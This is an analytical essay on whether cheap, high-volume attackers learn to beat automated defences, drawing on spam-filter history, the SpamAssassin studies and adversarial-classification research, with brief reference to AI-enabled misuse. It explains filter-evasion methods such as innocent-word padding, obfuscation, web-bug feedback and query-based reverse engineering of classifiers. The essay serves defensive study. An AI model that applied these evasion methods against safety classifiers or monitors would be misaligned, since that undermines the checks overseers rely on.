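# Do cheap, high-volume attackers learn their way to effective AI-enabled attacks? The evidence from spam filtering

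## What would it mean for a mass attacker to learn?

Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging, usually sent to sell something or to defraud people. Since the 1990s, email providers have fought it with filters, programs that score each incoming message and block or set aside those above a threshold, and spammers have kept sending it. This contest of about thirty years is one of the longest records of cheap, high-volume attackers working against automated defences. People, many of them with little skill, now use AI systems to write fraudulent messages and malicious code. The record of spam bears on whether such attackers eventually learn to make good attempts by making a great many clumsy ones.

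The earliest known spam dates from 1978, when the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation announced a new machine to over 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) dates mass campaigns from 1994, when the law firm Canter & Siegel posted advertisements for its immigration services to more than six thousand newsgroups on Usenet, a network of public discussion boards. By 1996 at least one programmer was sorting junk mail with a statistical filter, but the method caught on only after August 2002, when the programmer Paul Graham published an essay that set off dozens of filtering projects. In 2003 the United States passed the CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on commercial bulk mail. Between then and 2010, according to the history *Spam* (Brunton, 2013), the trade became global and largely criminal. Spammers came to rely on botnets, networks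 of hijacked computers under one operator's control. The security company Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 as spam.

AI-enabled attacks are much newer than spam and harder to observe as a whole. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable it had found, so most ordinary attempts remain unseen. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported no new tactics in the cyber operations the company had disrupted. Thirteen months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents act on their own. That is a large change, but it doesn't show whether the crude majority of attackers is improving. In *Keep going, bro. You've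 got this!*, Biasini (2026) used prompt logs that attackers had left on their own machines and found that novices got limited results, which they could hardly improve. According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), low-skilled criminals got little from AI coding tools that ready-made scripts did not already give them. This evidence covers a couple of years at most, which is why this report goes back to spam.

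### The hypothesis and its rivals

Suppose a spammer sends a million badly written messages a day and a filter blocks 990,000 of them. Ten thousand arrive, and perhaps ten people buy something. That would be a respectable response rate for spam, which *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) put at 15 per million at best, compared with 3,000 per million for a catalogue sent by post.

Spam is a poor way to persuade people, but it looks like a rather good way to run experiments, because the sender gets a million trials a day at almost no cost and can vary the wording, timing and return address at will. This suggests the hypothesis that volume gives attackers practice, practice leads to adaptation (any change of method in response to a defence), and adaptation eventually leads to a breakthrough. A breakthrough here means a rise in yield, the profit or harm per message sent, that persists after defenders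 have responded, so one bad week for a filter doesn't count.

Any of the steps can fail. A sender learns nothing from a million trials if the results never get back to them. They can also change methods every week without improving, and a real gain may last only until the next filter update.

In 2002, Graham wrote that "Spam evolves" and compared most earlier defences to pesticides that only create resistant bugs. But he expected a filter that relearns from new mail to keep up with spammers and force them to make their sales pitches so bland that hardly anyone would respond. He expected many spammers to give up at that point. One rival to the hypothesis is therefore attrition, in which spammers adapt but lose the responses that made spam profitable. Another is a treadmill, in which both sides keep changing and neither gains an advantage.

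The pesticide comparison is slightly odd for a theory of learning, though, because the insects in a sprayed field don't learn anything. The susceptible ones die and the resistant ones breed, so a farmer who looks only at the survivors sees a tougher pest.

### Four processes that look like learning

When a provider sees more spam getting past its filter, at least four different things could be happening, each with a different cause and remedy.

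Individual senders may be improving. This is learning in the ordinary sense, and showing it requires the most evidence. Researchers have to follow the same sender for months, confirm that the sender has not switched tools, and find that later campaigns do better than earlier ones against defences of the same strength. If a sender's spam this year beats last year's filter but does no better than usual against this year's, the sender has changed without gaining on the filters. If experienced senders do no better than beginners using the same software, practice probably does not explain their results.

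Selection can raise the average success rate of attackers without any of them improving. Suppose ten spammers send a million messages a day each. Nine of them get 1% past the filter and the tenth gets 10%, so the average is 1.9%. If six of the weaker spammers give up, the average among the remaining four rises to 3.25%, though none of them has improved. The number of spam messages reaching inboxes falls from 190,000 a day to 130,000. To detect selection, an investigator has to track senders as well as messages. The signs are that senders leave, the weakest leave first, and the success rates of those who stay don't change. Brunton describes something similar after 2003, when laws and filters drove out the semi-legitimate online marketers and left more resourceful criminals behind. We can't tell from a narrative history how much of the change came from departures and how much from survivors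 changing their methods, but the departures alone would have made the typical spammer look cleverer.

A third possibility is that attackers bought or downloaded something better. Such gains tend to appear suddenly and in many places at once, with unrelated senders using the same code or template, and they should shrink if the supplier disappears. In spam's history, the botnet let people send far more mail for far less money, whether or not they could write a better message. More recently, *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) reported that criminals were trading prompts, tools and access more than building their own AI. Investigators can also measure copying, at least where they can see who received which attack and when. In Tensor Trust, an online game of attacks on AI prompts, *What Victims Take Away* (2026) traced 23.2% of successful hijacks to texts that players had received before they first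 used them.

Attackers may also do better because they have moved to easier targets. Ferrara's chronology has spam reaching instant messaging in 1997, search engines in 1998, online reviews in 2005 and mobile phones in 2007, and a spammer who reached a new medium before its filters did could do well with old tricks. Attackers can also pursue a different payoff. According to Brunton, filtering made small sales unprofitable, and spammers turned to identity theft and card fraud, where one success was worth far more. Profit per message can rise this way even if the messages are no better. One can tell whether attackers have improved or only moved by checking whether the same people now do better against their old target.

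Several of these can happen together, and in spam they probably did, but the best defense depends on which one dominates. If senders improve mainly through practice, they may learn from every blocked message, so a provider should consider carefully what its filter reveals. Targeting the sellers makes more sense if senders improve mainly by buying better tools.

### How a filter decides

All of this depends on what it takes to get past a filter, and the basic method is simple enough to work through by hand.

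The older design is a list of rules with points attached. SpamAssassin, a free filter that volunteers maintain under the Apache Software Foundation, checks each message against many rules, adds up the points for those it triggers, and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* gives a real case of a spam message that triggered six rules. Three rules about web-style formatting and font colours added 0.1 points each. The lack of a plain-text version added 0.32, and exclamation marks in the subject line added 0.65, the most of any rule. The sixth rule, an uncertain verdict from the statistical part of the filter, added 0.001. The total was about 1.3 against a threshold of 9, so the message went through. Doubling the points for exclamation marks, as the developers suggest, would have raised the total only to about 1.9.

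Someone has to decide how many points each spam-like feature adds to a message's score, and Graham complained that nobody, including the developer, knows what such scores mean. He instead took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and compared how often each word appeared in the two sets. For a new message, his program picked the fifteen words that most strongly indicated either spam or legitimate mail, used Bayes' rule to combine their evidence into a probability that the message was spam, and treated it as spam if that probability was above 90%.

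Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. Start with a message that is as likely to be spam as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose it contains a word that is 40 times likelier to appear in spam than in legitimate mail. Multiply:

1 × 40 = 40 to 1, which is a probability of 40/41, or 97.6%.

Graham's filter would block that. Now the sender adds a second word, one that is 10 times likelier to appear in legitimate mail. Divide:

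40 ÷ 10 = 4 to 1, which is a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

The message is now below the 90% line and gets through, with the offending word still in it.

Multiplying like this treats the words as independent evidence, which they are not, since people who write "mortgage" also tend to write "rate". The method is called "naive Bayes" because of this simplification, but it works surprisingly well. The starting odds also matter. If four in five messages are spam, the calculation starts at 4 to 1, and the same two words bring it to 16 to 1, or 94%, which puts the padded message back above the threshold. A sender who wants to exploit innocent words therefore needs to know something about the recipient and the other mail arriving with the message. In Graham's own inbox, mentioning the programming language Lisp almost guaranteed that a message would get through, because his friends wrote about it and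 spammers did not, but the word would have made no difference in most people's inboxes.

A points list changes only when someone edits it, while Graham's word counts change whenever a user deletes a message as spam. If a spammer misspells a word to dodge the filter, the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling was, because nobody else uses it.

### Why filters stay lenient

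Providers avoid lowering the threshold far enough to block all spam because the filter would also block more legitimate messages. These errors are called false positives. Graham found that looking for the single word "click" would catch 79.7% of his spam but also 1.2% of his real mail. He thought that, for most users, losing a real message is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam.

*On the effects of lowering your SpamAssassin threshold* (Mason, 2008) reports the developers' own measurements of the trade-off between the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate mail marked as spam, and the miss rate, which is the share of spam that gets through.

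| Threshold | Legitimate mail marked as spam | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (default) | 0.06% | 1.49% |
| 4.5 | 0.10% | 1.13% |
| 4.0 | 0.15% | 0.91% |
| 3.0 | 0.43% | 0.26% |

Suppose a provider handles a million legitimate messages and a million spams a day. Lowering the threshold from 5.0 to 3.0 would stop another 12,300 spams and lose another 3,700 real messages, or one real message for every 3.3 spams stopped. That falls well short of Graham's ten-to-one ratio. Even lowering it from 5.0 to 4.5, which stops nine spams for each real message lost, falls slightly short. The ratios would differ for a provider with much more spam than legitimate mail, but it would still have to lose more real messages to stop more spam.

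Large providers have reason to be even more cautious. Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail SpamAssassin Conf* describes the default of 5 as "quite aggressive", recommends 8 or 10 for an internet provider, and advises against deleting marked messages automatically because "your users will complain". False positives also help explain why statistical filtering started slowly. Brunton notes that one early Bayesian filter misjudged 1.16% of legitimate mail, compared with 0.03% for Graham's filter on his own mail. A person who gets a hundred real messages a day would lose about one a day to the first filter and about one a month to the second.

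This leniency helps anyone who sends a million poor messages. At SpamAssassin's default setting, a miss rate of 1.49% would let nearly 15,000 of them through, assuming they were ordinary spam for their day. The sender wouldn't have to learn anything, because a tolerant filter lets some spam through by design. A small share of successes therefore can't by itself be evidence of skill.

### Four measures of success

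A spammer can "get better" by several measures, and one can easily rise without the others. Volume is the number of messages sent. The evasion rate is the share of them that get past the filter. Yield is profit or harm per message sent, or per unit of the attacker's effort. Total harm is what everyone loses, including people who never buy or click.

Suppose the earlier sender, who got 10,000 of a million messages delivered and found ten buyers, makes $20 from each sale. The filter blocks many of the messages because of their sales talk, so the sender cuts the text to a friendly line and a link. Three times as many messages get through, but only one reader in 5,000 buys, down from one in 1,000, and revenue falls from $200 to $120. Disappointed, the sender then triples the volume. According to Brunton, a person needs 4.4 seconds on average to recognise and discard a spam. The other figures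 are invented.

| | Sales pitch | Friendly line | Friendly line, triple volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent per day | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Evasion rate | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Messages delivered | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Buyers | 10 | 6 | 18 |
| Takings | $200 | $120 | $360 |
| Takings per million sent | $200 | $120 | $120 |
| Recipients' time lost | 12 hours | 37 hours | 110 hours |

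An engineer who measured only the evasion rate would conclude after the first change that the spammer had become three times as effective, even though the spammer was earning 40% less. After the second change, the spammer earns more per day than ever before, but each message still earns less than the original pitch did, even before subtracting the cost of the extra capacity. Neither change is a breakthrough by the strict definition, yet recipients now lose about nine times as many hours.

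## Do attackers change their methods when filters catch them?

Since 1998 Bruce Guenter has collected email sent to spam traps, which are addresses that nobody uses for real correspondence, so almost everything they receive is spam. Old versions of the filter SpamAssassin can still be downloaded. Researchers can therefore run a 2002 filter on 2010 spam, or a 2010 filter on 2002 spam, and see how well each generation of rules catches each generation of spam.

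### Old filters and new spam

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, took 2.2 million messages that had reached Guenter's traps between 1998 and early 2010 and ran each one through six releases of SpamAssassin, from 2002, 2003, 2004, 2005, 2007 and 2009. They switched off the rules that consult outside blacklists of known spam senders, because they could not always get past versions of the lists. That left the rules about a message's wording and construction.

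Those rules changed quickly. The 2002 release had 655. For the 2003 release the developers dropped 347 and added 283, and for the 2009 release they dropped 253 and added only 92. Developers write rules for the spam they are seeing, so each new rule is evidence of something spammers were doing when it was added.

The researchers first counted how many of each release's new rules an average message triggered each year. A 2007 rule for misspellings of Cialis, for example, counted only towards the 2007 release, even though the 2009 release still had it. For five of the six releases, the count fell after the release came out. The exception was the 2009 release, which spammers had had only eight months to react to.

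They then matched each message to the release whose complete set of rules it triggered most. The most striking result was for release 3.2.0, from January 2007, which was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Calais Guerra and colleagues concluded that spammers notice when a filter has detected their tactics and start to drop them.

Spammers did not all change their methods at once. In 2010, the newest filter rules best matched about 60% of spam, the 2007 rules best matched more than 15%, and even older rules best matched the rest. The researchers attribute this to "outdated spammers", who use old bulk-mailing software or still believe in old tricks. The share of spam that best matched the 2007 rules also rose again in 2010. Some spammers may have gone back to a tactic that the newer rules no longer covered well, which is a risk whenever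 developers delete old rules.

### Tactics that died and tactics that didn't

*Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (Pu and Webb, 2006) sorted spam tactics by whether spammers kept using them. It used "extinction" for a tactic whose share of spam fell to zero or nearly zero during the study, and "coexistence" for one that kept its share even though filters could detect it.

Their example of decline was obfuscation with HTML, the code behind web pages, which email can also carry. Spammers broke up a telltale word such as "Viagra" with bits of code that mail programs do not display, so the recipient saw the whole word but a simple filter detected only fragments. The trick took off in 2003 and slowly declined from the end of that year. Their example of coexistence was the use of illegal characters in the subject line, which are characters that email standards do not allow there in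 raw form. SpamAssassin had a rule against these from its 2003 release. The share of spam using them dipped at first and then climbed, from about 1% before the rule to about 5% after it, and fell only after 2008. Something other than the filter may have kept the tactic going, possibly spam in languages such as Russian and Chinese, whose characters poorly written software can leave unencoded.

Calais Guerra and colleagues had several releases, so they could tell when the rule for each tactic was introduced and compare the tactic's share of spam before and after that date. These are some of the larger changes they found.

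| Tactic or feature | First release with a rule | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly forged Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| HTML with no plain-text version | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name looks like a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
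| Sender's name mentions drugs | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Most tactics declined after SpamAssassin added a rule against them. Careless forgeries and text in all capitals declined most, and the maker of a bulk-mailing program could fix both in a single update. Several of the features that became more common concern how the sending computer identifies itself. These features are typical of hijacked home computers, and a spammer who rents a botnet can't easily change them. They would therefore have become more common as more spam came from botnets, whatever SpamAssassin's developers did.

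*Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008) replicated Pu and Webb's study using 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007. It classed 51% of SpamAssassin's tests as extinct and 31% as coexisting, compared with 48% and 13% in the original study. The rest fluctuated too much to fit either group.

The agreement on extinction is weaker evidence than it looks. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own. These counted a tactic as extinct even if it had hardly ever appeared, and a tactic could not count as coexisting if it was missing from the final month. With about 3,400 messages a month, a rare tactic could easily be missing by chance.

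### Would the old tactics have faded anyway?

The tactic a new rule targets should decline if spammers react to the rule, but it would probably decline even if they ignored the rule. Developers write rules for tactics that are common at the time, and an unusually common tactic has more room to fall than to rise.

Suppose there are 100 tactics, and each comes in and out of fashion for reasons that have nothing to do with filters. In any year a tactic has a one-in-five chance of appearing in 10% of spam, and otherwise it appears in 2%. A developer looks at this year's spam and writes rules for the twenty or so tactics that stand at 10%. A few years later, the average share of those same tactics will be about

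0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

It has fallen by almost two-thirds, and no spammer has looked at the rules.

This selection effect would also make each set of rules look best on spam from just before its release, because the developers could only have studied spam that already existed. Leaving aside the 2002 release, which had no predecessor in the comparison, Calais Guerra and colleagues found that every release did best on spam from the year before it came out. They took this as a clear sign that spammers start adapting as soon as a release appears, but the peak would have come in about the same place even if spammers had not adapted.

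The drop between 2006 and 2007 may partly reflect a change in the spam traps rather than in spammers' methods. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) uses the same archive and reports Guenter's explanation for a spike in the archive's volume during 2006. One of the traps had a wildcard address, which accepts mail for any name at a domain, and it was receiving more and more spam, most of it duplicates. Guenter disabled it after 2006. If the spam at that address happened to match the 2007 rules, then removing it caused some of the fall from 65% to under 30%.

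Timing is a better test, because a reaction can't come before the thing it reacts to. HTML obfuscation was in decline by the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin's 2004 release introduced rules against it. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, presented figures from the security company Sophos on 28 million spam messages caught in its traps between July 2003 and April 2004. The share that used HTML comments to split up words was already falling in those months. Calais Guerra and colleagues, who found that the rules first appeared in the 2004 release, thought this fitted the idea that filtering had killed the tactic, but the earlier decline counts against that explanation.

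Other filters might still have started the decline. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, wrote that some filters already removed bogus code and counted it as further evidence of spam. Graham-Cumming thought some spammers had realised that tricks made their messages easier to spot. Sometimes the cause may have been unrelated to filters. According to Calais, Pires and colleagues (2008), in *A Campaign-based Characterization of Spamming Strategies*, Pu and Webb's results suggested that some tricks might have disappeared because of something like a bug fix in an email program.

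The most direct test comes from Mason's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), which follows one rule through its first year. The rule matched one format of the boundary, a string of characters that separates the parts of a message. The sending software generates this string, and readers never see it. The format appeared in 17% of the developers' spam and in none of their legitimate mail. A volunteer contributed the rule on 15 May 2004, it entered SpamAssassin's public source code the next day, and it reached ordinary users in a release in mid-September. The rule should have begun to fail in late May if spammers were reading the source code, or in the autumn if they waited for the release.

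The rule worked about equally well for the first four months and declined a little after the release, but it was still catching a good portion of spam in May 2005. Any spammer could have evaded it by changing a string that no customer would notice. Mason suspected that many spammers used pirated copies of bulk-mailing programs and so could not get updates. He also thought SpamAssassin was not much of a target compared with AOL's filters, which protected many more gullible people.

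Mason chose this rule to show that a good rule can last, so the example is no more typical than the tactics that vanished. Still, it shows that publishing a rule is not enough to make spammers abandon a tactic, even when changing it would take almost no effort.

### How fast does spam change?

In early 2004, Terry Sullivan argued in *The Myth of Spam Volatility* that, contrary to the common view, spam evolves slowly. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan recorded which SpamAssassin rules each of 2,500 spam messages triggered, then applied principal component analysis, which combines many overlapping measurements into a few composite ones. The first composite, which kept 70% of the information, stayed the same over time, while the second, which kept 16%, changed.

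The data came from one person's mail. In a message to the developers of another filter, SpamBayes, Juntunen (2004) described saving every spam received since late 2000 and running about 12,000 of them through SpamAssassin. Juntunen added that spam "changes a lot more slowly than common thought suggests". Skip Montanaro, a SpamBayes developer, pointed out that 86% was not a detection rate, and that a useful filter had to catch more than 99% of spam. Juntunen agreed, but stood by the finding that tactics change slowly.

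Montanaro's objection matters because a small change can be enough to get spam past a filter. If a message scores 5.5 points against a threshold of 5, removing one feature worth a single point gets it through, while almost all its measurable properties stay the same. Sullivan also used only one version of SpamAssassin, so a new trick for which that version had no rule would not have shown up in the results.

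Wang, Irani and Pu concluded nearly the opposite, that spam was becoming more sophisticated. They studied 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013 and used software to sort the text into ten topics. Business offers were the most common topic until 2004. After that, the top topic changed more often, from sexual products to free goods, newsletters, medicines and finally fake account notices. The average number of computers that handled a message on its way rose from two to almost eight. Spammers copied in long lists of recipients less often, possibly because filters had begun to count them.

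Their evidence shows variety more clearly than sophistication. They did not run the messages through any filter, so they could not tell whether a change helped spam get past one. Some changes also reversed. Before 2003, most spam came as a single block of text. For several years after that, about half came in multiple parts, but by the first half of 2013 more than 80% was a single block again.

The study's topics should also be treated with some caution. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) criticises the study for not discussing concealed content as a limit on its word analysis. Spammers often pad messages with innocent white text on a white background, which a word-counting program will include. One of the ten topics consists of words like "united", "states", "university" and "government", which could easily be padding. The most common words in June 2008 included "dass", "kinder"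 and "angst", which are all ordinary German words. The simplest explanation is a batch of spam in German, though Wang and colleagues took "dass" as the name of a defence system on a fighter aircraft.

A lot of what changes in spam follows the news and the calendar. Fawcett tested one archive of spam from 2002, which received about 146 messages a week, for weeks in which a word appeared significantly more often than usual. Words from the "Nigerian money" scam, such as "lagos" and "beneficiary", surged in week 18. The names of pornographic actresses surged in weeks 31 and 32, and "christmas" surged around the holiday. In April 2003, spam for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men surged and soon died down. None of these bursts was a response to filters. Fawcett did think spammers were in an arms race with filters, and gave disguised spellings like "v.ia.g.ra" as an example, but the bursts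 he measured were in subject matter.

There is one measurement of evasion tricks in real users' mail, which Geoff Hulten of Microsoft presented at a conference in 2004. Hotmail volunteers had sorted random samples of their own mail into spam and legitimate messages. According to notes on Apache's wiki, the average number of tricks per spam rose from 1.33 in 2003 to 1.73 in 2004. Graham-Cumming found that spam with no tricks was becoming more common at around the same time, although 80% of spam still had some. Both findings can be true if some spammers were abandoning tricks while others were adding more.

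Another way to measure change is to test a filter that has learned only from old mail. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, did this with eight months of one person's email. They measured error as the chance that the filter would rate a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam message. After training on the previous month's mail, the error was 0.02%. After training on mail that was six or seven months old, it was five to ten times as high, but still only 0.1% to 0.2%.

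The filter did worse when trained on old legitimate mail and new spam than when trained on old mail of both kinds, even though half of its examples were newer. It had partly learned to tell old messages from new ones, using dates, server names and software version numbers. A researcher who missed this would have blamed spammers for errors caused by the age difference between the two sets of training messages.

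Over longer periods, the results depend heavily on the choice of legitimate mail. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained a separate filter on each year's spam and tested it on the other years from 2000 to 2016. The filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed accurate throughout. The one trained on spam from 2000 got much worse after 2001, possibly because it had so little spam to learn from.

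This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because all the legitimate mail came from the energy company Enron, mostly around 2000 and 2001. "Dave" and "daren" were among the words that most strongly marked a message as legitimate. A filter that identifies legitimate mail by the names of Enron's staff can reject spam from any year, even if it has learned little about spam itself.

### Malware under its wrapping

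Researchers have run similar tests on malware (programs written to do harm), and one suggests where the change happens. In *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012) studied more than 3,500 samples from three malware families over more than five years. Malware authors commonly run their programs through a packer, which compresses or encrypts the code so that each copy looks different from the outside. Singh and colleagues removed the packing and compared the instructions underneath.

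These malware families showed almost no drift. Later versions resembled a randomly chosen early version about as closely as other early versions did. A classifier, a program trained to recognise the malware, was almost as accurate without retraining on newer samples as with it. The malware writers constantly changed the wrapping but hardly touched the contents, much as a spammer might spell "Viagra" in fifty ways while making the same offer.

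Singh and colleagues warned that their three malware families might not be typical. The way they chose the families also creates a selection effect, because antivirus analysts sort malware into families partly by shared code. If an author thoroughly rewrote a program, it might have been given a new family name and left out of the study.

*Measuring the Speed of the Red Queen's Race* (Harang and Ducau, 2018), which looked at malware more broadly, attributed drift to a combination of attackers retiring old campaigns, starting new ones and modifying those already running. Only the modifications require anyone to revise an earlier attack. The retirements and new campaigns could come from some attackers leaving and others arriving.

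Legitimate software also changes, and that alone can make a detector outdated. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) assume that detectors soon become outdated because both malware and legitimate software evolve. They do not measure how fast this happens, and their samples end in 2020, before the current AI tools existed.

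### How much of the change was improvement?

A spammer can send a million different messages without learning anything new. Calais and colleagues collected 97.5 million spam messages over a year from 2006 to 2007, using decoy computers that posed as open mail relays. These included 6.9 million distinct messages, but when the researchers grouped messages with the same purpose and the same method of disguise, they found only 16,115 campaigns. Bulk-mailing programs produced most of the variety by automatically inserting random text and altering web addresses.

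The best evidence on whether the campaigns themselves got better at evasion comes from a second analysis by Calais Guerra and colleagues. They grouped their 2.2 million messages by which SpamAssassin releases caught them, and found four groups. The descriptions in the table below summarize when each group was common.

| Kind of spam | Share of archive | Caught by 2002 rules | Caught by 2005 rules | Caught by 2007 rules | Caught by 2009 rules |
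|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly before 2002 | 11% | 17% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| "Classical", most common until about 2004 | 41% | 57% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Most common from about 2004 | 36% | 7% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Growing from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 2% | 0% | 100% |

The third row shows a real shift in tactics. Around 2004, most spam changed to a form that SpamAssassin's content rules rarely caught until the 2007 release. The new rules caught practically all of it, but many spammers kept sending it. In 2010 it still made up almost half of the spam in the traps, and the "classical" kind made up about another 20%. Roughly 70% of spam was therefore of types that the current rules caught almost every time.

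Those senders may not have known, or may not have cared, since many mailboxes had an older filter or none. The trap data can't show which, because traps record everything spammers send them, including messages that filters would block, and not what reached readers.

The newest kind of spam is the best candidate for successful adaptation. It made up less than 10% of spam every year until 2007, when it started to grow, and the 2007 rules missed all of it. In June 2009 the developers released rules that caught all of it. Spammers had therefore found a way around SpamAssassin's content rules that worked for about two years, though the blacklists that the researchers switched off for their tests may have stopped some of this spam in practice. This was better evasion, but it wasn't a breakthrough, because it didn't outlast the defenders' response.

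Spammers clearly changed their methods, and filters probably caused some of the change, though the selection effect makes it hard to say how much. There is much less evidence that spammers improved. These studies count messages, not senders, so they can't show whether the new tactics came from experienced spammers who had learned, newcomers, or people who had bought better bulk-mailing software. They also can't show whether the new tactics made money, because spam traps provide no data on sales.

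## How much can a sender learn from a filter's responses?

Spam traps show what spammers sent but not what they learned afterwards. In the 2000s, several researchers worked out how much a sender could learn by seeing some sign of a filter's decisions. Most of their results concern the simple filters of that time, which added up evidence word by word.

### What volume buys

Suppose a spammer writes n variants of a message, and each has the same small chance p of getting past the filter, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

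1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each variant independently has a probability p = 0.001 of passing the filter, a spammer who sends a thousand variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and three thousand variants raise that to 95%. With enough variants, the spammer is almost certain to get something through. But the thousandth variant is no more likely to pass than the first. The deliveries are due to luck, and each one still takes a thousand messages on average.

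To learn anything, the sender has to see which variant got through. A single success might be a fluke, so suppose the sender tries ten more copies. If it was a fluke, there is about a 1% chance that any of them will get through, while most should get through if the variant really beats the filter. The sender then has to work out which feature made the difference, or the discovery is lost when the wording changes. All this has to happen before the filter learns to block the variant.

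The formula also overstates the number of independent trials. A thousand messages with different wording but the same link will all fail if the filter blocks that link. Much of the variety that Calais and colleagues found in spam was closer to this kind of repetition than to separate trials.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes attacks on the Bayesian filter POPFile with and without feedback. When Graham-Cumming padded a short spam with random words and got no feedback, 0.04% of the messages got through. At that rate, a sender of 10,000 messages would get about four through on average, with a 98% chance of at least one. Graham-Cumming then added a web bug, a remote image that tells the sender when somebody opens the message, and trained a second Bayesian filter on the words that had worked. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this method found a small set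 of words that could get spam past that user's filter. The sender did learn from the feedback, but only about one user's filter, and the method fails if the user's mail program doesn't load remote images.

### Filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues gave their hypothetical spammer much more information. They modelled filtering as a game between the filter's owner and the spammer. The owner gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, most of all from blocking a legitimate message, and may also have to spend resources measuring some features. The spammer gains when spam gets through but loses something with each change to the message, because changes take effort or weaken the sales pitch.

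The spammer's best strategy is to find the cheapest set of changes that brings the message below the threshold, and to make them only if they cost less than a delivery is worth. In the simplest of the spam experiments, a delivery was worth 20 and each added word cost 1. A spammer who needs 12 innocent words adds them and gains 8 overall, but one who needs 25 sends the message unchanged and the filter blocks it.

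A filter can account for spammers altering their messages to get past it. For each message that looks legitimate, the filter identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have changed into it, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. A message can then become suspicious because a few very innocent words put it just below the threshold.

Dalvi and colleagues tested a filter designed to anticipate a spammer's changes, using 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. With the mildest of their three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams when they were unaltered and all 481 when the spammer could add words. The new filter missed 93 of the spams with added words and blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary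 filter missed 408 spams and the new filter missed 164.

These results depend heavily on the filter moving last. The spammer knew every weight in the ordinary filter but did not expect the filter to react, while the filter knew the exact penalty the spammer faced for each change.

Dalvi and colleagues therefore continued the version of the game in which the spammer adds words. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and attacked that model, and then the filter adapted. The words added in one round appeared in so much spam that the next model no longer counted them as innocent, so the spammer dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, they looked innocent again and the spammer went back to them. As this cycle repeated, the filter's payoff alternated between two values. This is an example of the treadmill, since the spammer had a good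 reason for every change but gained no lasting advantage.

A more stable outcome is possible in theory. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a simplified version of the game, in which each change either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible, always has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. But both sides would need to know the exact probability of every possible message to find it. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton also investigated whether spammers and filters could reach an equilibrium.

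### How many test messages would it take?

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers rarely have perfect knowledge of a filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can learn more only by sending test messages, or queries, and seeing whether the filter blocks them. The attacker tries to find a message that gets through and is still close to the spam it wants to send, which may be much easier than working out the whole filter.

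Let a(x) be the cost of message x, for instance the number of words changed from the sender's ideal sales pitch. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among messages that the filter lets through. Lowd and Meek call a type of filter "ACRE k-learnable" (ACRE stands for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if an attacker can always find a message that gets through at no more than k times this minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially. Roughly, the number of queries can grow like the square or cube of the number of words, but it can't double with each extra word. Trying every combination would take far too many queries, because 1,000 words that can each be present or absent make 2^1000 possible messages.

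The paper's main results concern linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature, as SpamAssassin does with its points. Naive Bayes is also linear if it adds log odds instead of multiplying odds. When features vary continuously and the attacker measures the total change to a message as a weighted sum of the changes to its features, the attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the filter. When the features are words that are either present or absent, and every word counts equally, the attacker can evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

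For the second result, the attacker starts with a message that gets through, undoes any unnecessary changes, and then looks for single changes that can each replace two existing ones. When no such replacement is left, the message has at most twice as many changes as the minimum needed to get through. If another message could get through with fewer than half as many, at least one of its changes would have to do more to get past the filter than two of the current ones combined, and the attacker would already have found that replacement.

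This works even if the attacker does not understand the filter. Lowd and Meek proved that determining whether a given word can ever affect such a filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast.

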